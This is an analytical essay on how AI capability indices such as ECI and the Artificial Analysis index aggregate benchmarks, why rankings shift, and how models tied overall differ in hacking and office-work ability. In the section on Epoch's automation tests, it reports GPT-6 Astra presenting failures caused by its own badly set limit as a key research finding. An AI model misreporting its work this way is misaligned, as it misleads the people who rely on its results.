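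The answer matters most for untested skills. If nobody has tested how well two models with equal scores can plan a chemical attack, they should still be about equally good at it in a deep world, but in a contingent world their equal scores are weak evidence of this unless both developers happened to train that skill or both left it out.

A 2026 extension of ECI estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. They correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. The extension also places people on the scale, which doesn't work well with a single ability because most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

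The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the one-ability version. But only about 6% of the possible pairs of test and test-taker had a result, and the fit did not produce a unique set of abilities without extra assumptions. Two of these were that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new releases tend to improve on old ones. The four abilities therefore partly reflect those assumptions.

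These axes still measure ability. Tests of chemical and biological knowledge relevant to weapons fell on the same axis as ordinary science exams, which makes sense because both reward knowing a lot of science. But a score on that axis doesn't show whether a model would share what it knows.

### What a correlation of 0.73 allows

These strong correlations between ability tests don't imply that two models with the same score have the same abilities, let alone that they are alike in other respects.

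Under a linear model, knowing the result of one test reduces the spread of likely results on another to √(1 − r²) of its original size, where r is the correlation. For r = 0.73 that is 0.68, so about 68% of the original spread remains. If results on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, they still have one of about 10 points among models that tied on the other test. (Epoch AI's 0.73 is a correlation of ranks, so this is an approximation.)

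ECI should do better than a single test because it pools many. Its median correlation with a benchmark is 0.90, which still leaves about 44% of the spread in benchmark scores among models with the same ECI. For the benchmark with a correlation of 0.46, 89% of the spread remains, so the index is nearly useless as a guide to that skill.

Even these figures probably overstate how closely benchmarks agree on rival models. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher when a benchmark covers models from a wide range of dates. One of its benchmarks includes results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

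In a made-up example, a model's score on each of two tests is its general ability plus a skill specific to that test. Across all models, general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and each specific skill has one of 6, so the correlation between the tests is 100/(100 + 36), or 0.74. If general ability has a standard deviation of only 3 points among this year's leading models, the correlation among them falls to 9/(9 + 36), or 0.20, even though their specific skills vary as much as before. Among models with equal general ability, the correlation would be zero.

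A comparison of two models with the same index score depends on how much their specific skills vary, and that variation can be large even when the correlation across all models is high.

The case for inferring safety from ECI is weaker still, because ECI includes no well-known test of refusal, hijacking or deception. It barely measures even hacking ability. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build its Cyber ECI. Agreement between tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning can't show how models would score on a test outside that set. Safety behaviour may correlate with ability, but researchers have to measure that directly.

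### What the residuals contain

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score on a test and the score its index value predicts. On the two tests in the earlier example, a model at ECI 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Model P's residuals are therefore −13 points on WeirdML and +5 on ARC-AGI, and model Q's are +13 and −5.

If two models have the same ECI, the formula predicts the same score for both on every benchmark. Any difference between their actual scores is therefore a difference between their residuals, which the index leaves out.

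Mostly ignoring the residuals makes sense for some purposes, such as tracking the pace of AI progress. Ho and colleagues found that for benchmarks with more than 40 results, the one-number model explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. It was also better than most single benchmarks at predicting the length of software tasks an AI model can complete.

An individual model's scores can still differ widely from the predicted ones. In Epoch AI's formula, a benchmark's scores scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise. Before seeing any data, Epoch AI assumes that σ_b is about 0.1 for a typical benchmark. This gives a scatter of 10 points when the expected score is 50%, and 6 points when it is 90%. Two models with the same index score could easily differ by 14 points on a benchmark where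 both are expected to score 50%, and this would be within the normal scatter the formula allows.

Some of this scatter comes from luck, different settings or training on the test questions, so a single residual is weak evidence of a real strength. The evidence is stronger when the residuals are in the same direction across several tests of similar skills, or across several models from one developer. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They call this weak evidence that the two developers optimised for different things.

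Epoch AI's domain-specific indices make such patterns easier to see. To calculate them, Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit but recalculates each model's capability from one domain's tests. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, and less well on other things. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points in overall ECI but trails it by three in software engineering.

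Epoch AI scales the domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. They can therefore show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its level, but not that AI in general is improving faster at mathematics than at coding. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in a domain to get a score, but with so few tests, one lucky result can still shift the score a lot.

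Whole groups of models can also differ in this way. In a comparison covering the months from January 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, on the general index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a gap of six to seven months on the Cyber ECI. The two estimates come from different dates, so the gap may have changed. If the difference is real, the general index slightly overstates how close open-weight models are to the frontier in hacking.

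Residuals exist only for tests included in the fit. ECI predicts no score for honesty or resistance to hijacking, so two models can differ widely on both without this showing in their residuals.

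## Why rankings change when no model has changed

On 3 September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The next day it ranked below Astra, although neither model had changed. This kind of switch is called a rank reversal, and it can happen in three ways. Another model can enter or leave the comparison. The index's makers can change the tests or the weights, as happened here. Or, on an inferred index such as ECI, refitting to new data can change the scores of models that nobody has retested.

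### When another model joins the comparison

Belton and Gear gave the classic demonstration in 1983, in a critique of the analytic hierarchy process. In that method, the options' scores on each criterion are scaled to add up to 1. Their example has three options and three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, B is nine times as good as A or C. On the second, A is nine times as good as B or C. On the third, A, B and C score in the ratio 8 : 9 : 1. B wins overall with 0.47, ahead of A with 0.45 and C with 0.08.

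Adding D, an exact copy of B, moves A into first place with 0.37, while B and D get 0.29 each. D matches B's score on B's best criterion, so B's share of that criterion falls from 9/11 to 9/20. A's share of its own best criterion falls only from 9/11 to 9/12.

Saaty, who devised the method, and Vargas argued in 1984 that some rank reversals are legitimate. That may be true of goods that lose value as they become common, but releasing a copy of a model doesn't make the original worse at coding.

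Min-max scaling, which sets the lowest result on each test to 0 and the highest to 1, has a similar weakness. Here are four models on two equally weighted tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Plain average | Min-max score without C | Min-max score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 42 | 61 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| C | 100 | 35 | 67.5 | | 0.58 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

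C's score of 100 stretches the scale on test 1, so A's lead over B on that test shrinks from 0.67 to 0.40. C doesn't change the scale on test 2, where B's lead stays at 0.60. If A and B were the only models, each would get 1 on one test and 0 on the other, and they would tie. So with the same four results, A can be ahead of B, behind it or tied with it, depending on which other models are in the table. On the plain average, A leads by one point in every case.

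Rankings by win rate can also change when a new model is added. Suppose A beats B on three of five tests, so A has a win rate of 60% and B has 40%. B's developer then releases a slightly weaker model, C, which finishes just behind B on every test. C also beats A on the two tests that B wins. A now wins 6 of its 10 comparisons, while B wins 7 because it beats C on all five tests, so B ranks above A. A developer could in principle use this to push a model up a leaderboard.

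Average ranks have the same problem, since they contain the same information as win rates. Standard scores depend on the average and spread of the models included, and an Elo rating depends partly on the opponents. The pairwise-majority method from the OECD handbook can have the problem when its results form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A weighted average of percentages avoids the problem because each model's total depends only on its own results.

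The Artificial Analysis index is such an average, apart from its AA-Briefcase component, which uses Elo. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes the rating used in the index when it adds a model, so later entrants don't change it. The Elo shown on the website can still change. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, warns that a total recomputed from the website's figures may therefore not match the official one. A drawback of freezing is that two models added months apart were rated against different opponents.

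### Tests as voters

These leaderboards lack a property that social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, calls independence of irrelevant alternatives. A voting rule has this property if the order of A and B depends only on how voters rank A against B, and not on any third option. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule that uses only rankings can always meet this condition and also respect unanimous preferences, unless one voter decides everything. On a leaderboard, the tests are the voters, so the exception would be a single test that settled the whole ranking.

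*Vote'n'Rank* (2022), by Rofin and colleagues, was an early attempt to apply voting rules to AI benchmarks. It offered eight alternatives to the average, including the Borda count, which gives a model points for its place on each test, and Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals a model beats on a majority of tests. Such rules prevent a single very high score from putting a model first, and they can handle missing scores. But they work from rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to them.

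Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the order of models differs between its tests, and its sensitivity, meaning how far the overall ranking moves after a change that should be irrelevant. For the ranking-based benchmarks, they changed which other models were included. For the score-based benchmarks, they altered a test without changing its order of models. The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive.

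If every test puts the models in the same order, any sensible rule for combining the scores will give that order, and irrelevant changes can't alter it. When the tests disagree, the totals are closer, so small changes can reorder the models. Adding tests of refusal or honesty to a set of ability tests would probably make the set more diverse and the ranking less stable.

A stable ranking can also hide disagreement among the people who use it. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) studies LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. LMArena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model one quality score and uses the gap between two scores to predict how often one AI model will beat the other.

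The main example has six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in the reverse order. A second population contains ten groups with more varied tastes. Both populations produce the same head-to-head results, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f for both. Everyone in the second population has their favourite among the top three, but 40% of users in the first like those three models least.

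Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for this called local stability. A top-k list passes if no model outside it is preferred to everything on it by more than 1/k of users. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is more than a third, so the list fails. They also describe a method for picking a list that is guaranteed to meet a looser threshold of about 16/k. For a top three, this guarantee rules nothing out, since 16/3 is more than 100% of users. In experiments based on LMArena data, the method did much better than its guarantee, while the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes failed the test.

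A leaderboard built this way deliberately violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Model f deserves a place in the top three because a, b and c already serve everyone else, but f would add little if the list included a close copy of it. Ranking models this way is sensible for a shortlist, but a measurement of ability shouldn't depend on which other models are available.

### Nine versions in a year

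Freezing one rating keeps new models from changing existing scores on the Artificial Analysis index, but scores can still change when Artificial Analysis revises the index. It lists nine versions in use during 2026, from 4.0 in January to 5.0.1 in November. The table gives the scores announced at the time for each model at its highest setting.

| Model | 4.0 (9 June) | 4.1 (16 June) | 4.1.1 (August to 3 September) | 4.3 (7 September) | 5.0 (27 October) |
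|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | | 50 | |
| GPT-5.5 | about 60 | 55 | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | 66 | 53 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | | | 63 | 51 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 61 | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 61 | 47 | |

The change in June lowered scores but barely changed the gap between the top two models. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 at 64.9 on 9 June, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5. A week later, it moved to harder versions of several tests, and Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 55. Anyone who compared the two announcements without noticing the version number would have thought Fable 5 had got worse.

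Scores have fallen much further than that at other times. GPT-5.2 scored 73 on version 3.0, according to Aigazine, and 51 on version 4.0, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The analyst datamager noticed that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, even though the best models had improved a great deal.

In version 4.1.1, a minor update in August, Artificial Analysis switched to more capable AI graders on three tests and adopted a corrected version of a fourth. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. A model's score can therefore rise by almost three points even though its answers are no better.

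Some rankings reversed in September. On the 3rd, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the new model at 61, level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and behind both Muse Spark 1.3 and Fable 5.1, which led it by five points. On the 4th, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.2 of its index, in which Astra passed Muse Spark to rank second behind Fable 5.1 and led GPT-5.6 Sol by four points.

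The changes in weights explain a good part of this. Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase and about 80 lower on GDPval-AA v2, another test of professional work. Version 4.1.1 weighted GDPval-AA v2 at 20%. Version 4.2 cut that to 10% and added AA-Briefcase at 15%. It also added GDP.pdf, on which Astra scored five points higher, and reduced the weight of a customer-support test on which Astra scored lower.

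Astra improved most on hallucination, with a rate of 51% against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hallucination has a weight of 5% in the index, so this difference is worth about two points, or half of Astra's new lead over its predecessor. The small part of the index that measures something like honesty therefore had a noticeable effect on the score, though nobody could have identified it from the total alone.

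On 7 September, Artificial Analysis released version 4.3, replacing two more tests that together made up 15% of the index. Astra and Fable 5.1 now tied at 53. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra had scored 59.1% on the new terminal test and Fable 5.1 had scored 52.0%, a gap that amounts to 0.7 points on the index. Fable 5.1 still did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a scientific programming test. Claude Opus 5 had been two points ahead of Astra on version 4.1.1 and was now two points behind.

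In four days, one of Fable 5.1's five-point leads became a tie. Its five-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew to six points over the same period, so some gaps of this size do last.

Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase to the index the day after it published Astra's results on that test. There is little reason to think it was trying to help OpenAI, because Fable 5.1 led AA-Briefcase and Artificial Analysis had been planning the changes for months. But makers who revise an index after seeing the results could influence the order, even if they don't.

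Version 5.0 introduced four new or heavily revised tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the newly released Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58 and Astra second at 57. Fable 5.1, which had tied with Astra seven weeks earlier, was no longer in the top three. Six models led at least one of the nine tests, which helps explain why the order at the top depends so much on which tests are included.

The larger effect was on open-weight models, the best of which trailed the overall leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5.0. Two tests new to the index contribute nearly 7 of those 12 points. On HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10%, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 37%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15%, they scored 59% and 34%. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a different selection of tests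 would have made it look much closer to the leader.

The gap grew from 3 to 12 mostly because the measurement changed, so it would be misleading to say that open-weight models fell behind that autumn. The true gap may well have been larger than 3 already, with the old tests too easy to show it.

### Why ECI scores drift

ECI scores also change for models that nobody has retested, even though ECI has no table of weights to revise. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the models and benchmarks jointly, so new results can shift the scores of models whose own data are unchanged. Globaia, which charts AI progress from ECI data, tells its readers to expect shifts of a few points.

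In the previous section's example, Ben was ahead of Ana by 2.6 to 1.4 because the students who sat both exams typically got 90% on hers and 50% on his. Suppose many more students now sit both exams, and the typical marks become 80% and 70%. Ben's exam is then only about 0.5 units harder than Ana's, instead of 2.2. Ben's score drops to 0.9 and Ana's stays at 1.4, so she is now ahead, though neither has sat another exam.

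Models scored on the same benchmarks are less likely to swap places, because a change in a shared benchmark's difficulty affects them alike. They can still swap if the new data change a benchmark's estimated slope or noise, since that changes its implicit weight. Models P and Q in the previous section tied at about 150 because each point of P's lead on ARC-AGI counted for more than each point of Q's lead on WeirdML. If new results lowered ARC-AGI's estimated slope, Q would move ahead.

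ECI's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, are another source of drift. Suppose they are 2 units apart in the raw fit, and another model is 1 unit above GPT-5, so its ECI is 160. If new evidence then lowers GPT-5's estimated raw ability by 0.1, the anchors are 1.9 units apart and the other model is 1.1 units above GPT-5. Its ECI rises to 161.6. This rescaling can't change any model's rank, because it stretches the whole scale evenly, but it does change the gaps. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two anchor values.

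The size of a gap matters when people convert points into time. Epoch AI measured frontier progress at 14 points a year, so a three-point drift equals about two and a half months of progress. An estimate that one country's models are "four months behind" could change noticeably between two fits even if the order of the models stayed the same.

There is good evidence that the gaps between models' scores can change a lot while their order barely changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) inferred the quality of AI models from benchmark results and used it to estimate how fast the price of AI was falling at constant quality. The main estimate was 0.73 log points a year, or roughly a halving of prices each year. Zhu then excluded benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. The model rankings hardly moved, with a correlation of 0.998 between old and new, but the estimated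 rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original figure. Showing that an index's ranking is robust therefore does not show that calculations based on its scores are robust.

### Why makers revise anyway

Artificial Analysis revises its index because leading models saturate the tests and because developers can train towards public ones. The share of the index based on private questions or held-out answers rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5.0. This made the index more trustworthy, which no fixed set of public tests could have done.

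Artificial Analysis also said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out. It then decided to update the index because the frontier was moving so quickly, choosing relevance over stability.

New index versions make it harder to compare models across time. When Artificial Analysis released version 5.0 of its index, it gave new scores mainly to recent models. On 2 November, only 15 of the 110 entries in Raschka's gallery had a version 5.0 score. Raschka now keeps separate scores for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 and records the date of each. Globaia switched from the index to ECI because version 5.0 could no longer show progress since 2023.

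Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, alongside version 5.0 to fill this gap. It uses item response theory, the method behind ECI, to put models released years apart on one scale. It seems right to have one index for choosing between current models and another for following the trend. But the Progress Index could drift as ECI does unless Artificial Analysis freezes the old estimates.

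datamager built an index that does freeze them. Each new benchmark is calibrated against models that already have scores, and those scores never move. In a replay of four versions of the Artificial Analysis index, adding new benchmarks changed the old scores by exactly zero, whereas one of the official version changes had moved published scores by 30% on average. The weakness is that an early mistake becomes permanent. If the first tests overrated a model, every later benchmark calibrated against it would inherit some of the error, while Epoch AI's method can correct itself as evidence comes in.

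### What to do with a lead of one or two points

A policy reader should treat a lead of one or two points on either index as a tie. On the Artificial Analysis index, changing the graders and correcting one test moved a model by 2.7 points. On ECI, a lead of one or two points is smaller than the typical 90% interval and similar in size to the shifts a refit can cause. If Epoch AI publishes a probability that one model is more capable than the other, that probability is a better guide than the gap in scores.

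For larger leads, it helps to check whether the order holds in the previous version of the index and in a different index. The two models' scores should come from the same version or the same fit, and anyone who quotes them should give the version number and date. Readers who still need to choose between two close models should compare them on the tests most relevant to their decision. In September, a buyer who needed help with long business projects had reason to prefer Fable 5.1, and one who needed work done in a terminal had reason to prefer Astra, both before and after the two models tied on the index.

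## Models with similar overall scores and different agentic and cyber ability

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, third behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's hacking ability was far below that of the best American models. Together, these results suggest that a general index can hide a large difference in a dangerous capability, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

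### What Kimi K3 could and couldn't do

Kimi K3 was very good at office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it an Elo rating of 1668 on GDPval-AA v2, its test of professional tasks, compared with 1600 for Opus 4.8 and 1494 for GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 also scored 53% on the office workflows in AutomationBench-AA, the highest of any model.

Kimi K3 did even better on the long business projects in AA-Briefcase, which was not yet part of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives it an Elo rating of 1543, second only to Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501 and Opus 4.8 at 1347. On the usual Elo scale, its 196-point lead over Opus 4.8 means it would win about three out of four comparisons between the two. It could clearly keep a long job going, though it was slow and expensive, at 56 minutes and $10.57 per task.

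The hacking results were much worse:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of milestones reached | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Simulated network attack, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The 41 ExploitBench tasks use known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, and its 32% score came entirely from lesser milestones, so a single test's percentage can also hide an important difference. Zero successes in 41 tasks is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

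A human expert would need about 20 hours for the network attack. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, well behind the two most reliable models, which completed it six and seven times. The simulated company has no active defenders, but UK AISI and CAISI still concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Moonshot later released the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

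### Comparing Kimi K3 with models that had the same score

UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the American models that were best at hacking, which is a sensible way to measure how far Kimi K3 is from the frontier. But a group chosen for its hacking ability will nearly always hack better than a model chosen for its overall score, so we can't use the comparison to measure how much the index hides. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is two points ahead of Kimi K3 on the index, may have been in the group, but the group's average doesn't show how far ahead any one model was at hacking.

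Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are fairer comparisons for Kimi K3 because they scored within two points of it on the index. CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 lists ExploitBench scores of 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, which is 5.9 and 8.5 points lower, whereas it trailed the most cyber-capable models by 44 points.

The two reports may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first and 24.4% in the second. If the second set-up also added three points to Kimi K3's score, its true gap was about 9 points to Opus 4.8 and 11.5 to GPT-5.5. CAISI's earlier report doesn't give the rate at which those two models achieved arbitrary code execution, so they might be further ahead of Kimi K3 on the outcome that matters most.

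The network attack results are no evidence of a difference between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the same exercise in two of ten attempts in an earlier UK AISI test, compared with Kimi K3's one success. A model with a true success rate of 20% would complete it at most once in ten attempts about 38% of the time.

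Kimi K3 was probably somewhat worse at building exploits and much better at office work than models of similar overall ability. Its 196-point Elo lead over Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase is a more convincing example of a difference hidden by equal index scores than any of the hacking results.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were one point apart on the index but show the clearest difference in hacking ability. They nearly tied on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and Opus 4.8 scored 48.4%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3 points. GPT-5.5 also led by 17 points on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software benchmark, while Opus 4.8 led by 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified.

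Even hacking ability is hard to reduce to one number. Claude Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by 5 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher on UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, with 71.4% against 68.6%.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain plenty of office work and programming but few exploits. A model trained on those answers could match Fable at office work and programming without learning to write exploits.

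This is plausible but only a hypothesis. The Decoder supports it by noting that the American models showed strong hacking skills once evaluators had switched off their system-level safeguards, but those models would have shown the same skills whether or not Moonshot had copied anything. Fable 5 also came out only five weeks before Kimi K3, which was long enough to influence the last stages of training but probably not to account for most of Kimi K3's ability. If Kimi K3 was only 6 to 12 points behind models with similar index scores, there isn't much of a gap to explain.

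Moonshot may also have trained Kimi K3 towards popular tests, or put less effort into its hacking ability. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, notes that Kimi K3 seems brittle despite its exceptionally strong scores on the tasks that developers of the major proprietary models report, a pattern that training towards popular tests would produce. But Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, which is fully private, so training towards popular tests can't be the full explanation either.

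Evaluators could learn more by testing Kimi K3 on other subjects that Anthropic's classifiers block, such as parts of biology and chemistry. If distillation is the explanation, Kimi K3 should be unusually weak there too. If Moonshot trained towards popular tests, the model should be weak on unfamiliar tests in any subject.

### GLM-5.2, where the gap runs both ways

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking, so inferring its hacking ability from its overall score would have led to a slight underestimate. The two-month difference is small, given the uncertainty in both estimates.

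The gap between models also depends on the kind of hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* agrees with CAISI about short tasks. On 70 of them, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. In the 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which puts it almost seven months behind. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the network attack.

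GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the network attack and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the agentic ability to keep following a long plan. AISI considers this evidence weaker than the results from short tasks because it has fewer network exercises. CAISI's hacking score doesn't include any exercises like this, which may be why GLM-5.2 looks better on it.

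The contrast between software and science is much larger. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, it scored 91.4%, slightly above Opus 4.8's 90.9% and four points below GPT-5.5. A buyer who looked only at the science result would expect a frontier model. But GPQA Diamond is nearly saturated, so a high score on it does little to distinguish models. PortBench is more informative because it still separates the models and Z.ai couldn't have trained on it.

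Two models can also differ on an index but score almost the same on other tests. In July, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. But they scored within about two points of each other on each of CAISI's seven tests of software, science and mathematics. The only visible difference was in hacking, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond and DeepSeek scored an estimated 32%.

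These results are from mid-2026, and models' hacking ability has risen quickly since. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so that test can no longer distinguish between the best models. Kovacs (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have also beaten the hardest simulated network UK AISI has built (*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

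Open-weight models have improved too. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in November in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each. Kimi K3's result of zero out of 41 is therefore no longer a good guide to what open-weight models can do.

### Tied models on real work

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at the top of Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, with 169 each, and also tied on its Cyber ECI, with 171 each (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23, 2026). In this case the general score was a good guide to hacking ability, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cyber scores rest on only a few tests.

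Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round with six models and 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools and experiment planning. Each model got its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task. The scoring rubric was based on human reviewers' standards for employees.

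GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the rubric. GPT-6 Astra had a small lead on the ECI, and Epoch AI put the chance that it was the more capable model at 99%. The average quality of their work did not visibly differ, but 11 tasks are too few to rule out a modest difference.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had equal averages but made different mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style. A cluttered chart is obvious at a glance, but someone might well publish a false research finding, so the averages don't show the difference in how much checking the work needs.

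A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them. One task had already dropped out of the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI. In the November round, Hong found that both fell short of the standard for employees, but that result can't show whether they are equally good at this work.

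The two models score differently on GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 difficult professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. The gap is equivalent to about six tasks and could easily be chance. Safety classifiers also lowered both models' scores, so part of the gap may reflect refusals. These results are reasonably consistent with the models' tie on the ECI, since the best model from any other company scored 10.9%.

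### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

Most tests count how often a model is right on a single try. A model that is right 95% of the time might fail the same 5% of questions every time, or it might occasionally fail any of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming.

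The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Each model tried every question six times. The consistency score is the chance that four tries, drawn at random from the six, would all be right on all four questions in a family.

This measure is so demanding that one mistake in 24 answers cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%. There are 15 ways to choose four tries out of six, and only five of them leave out the wrong try.

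The exam covers three pairs of models that were tied, or nearly tied, on the ECI:

| Model | ECI | Right on a single try | Consistent | Consistent, vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | roughly tied with Fable 5.2 | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
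| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 94.1% | 76.6% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are 4 points apart on a single try and 19 points apart on consistency. The consistency gap is larger partly because that measure is stricter, but the single-try gap understates the difference. Fable 5.2 got 6.6% of its answers wrong and GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% wrong, so a user would run into three times as many errors with Fable 5.2.

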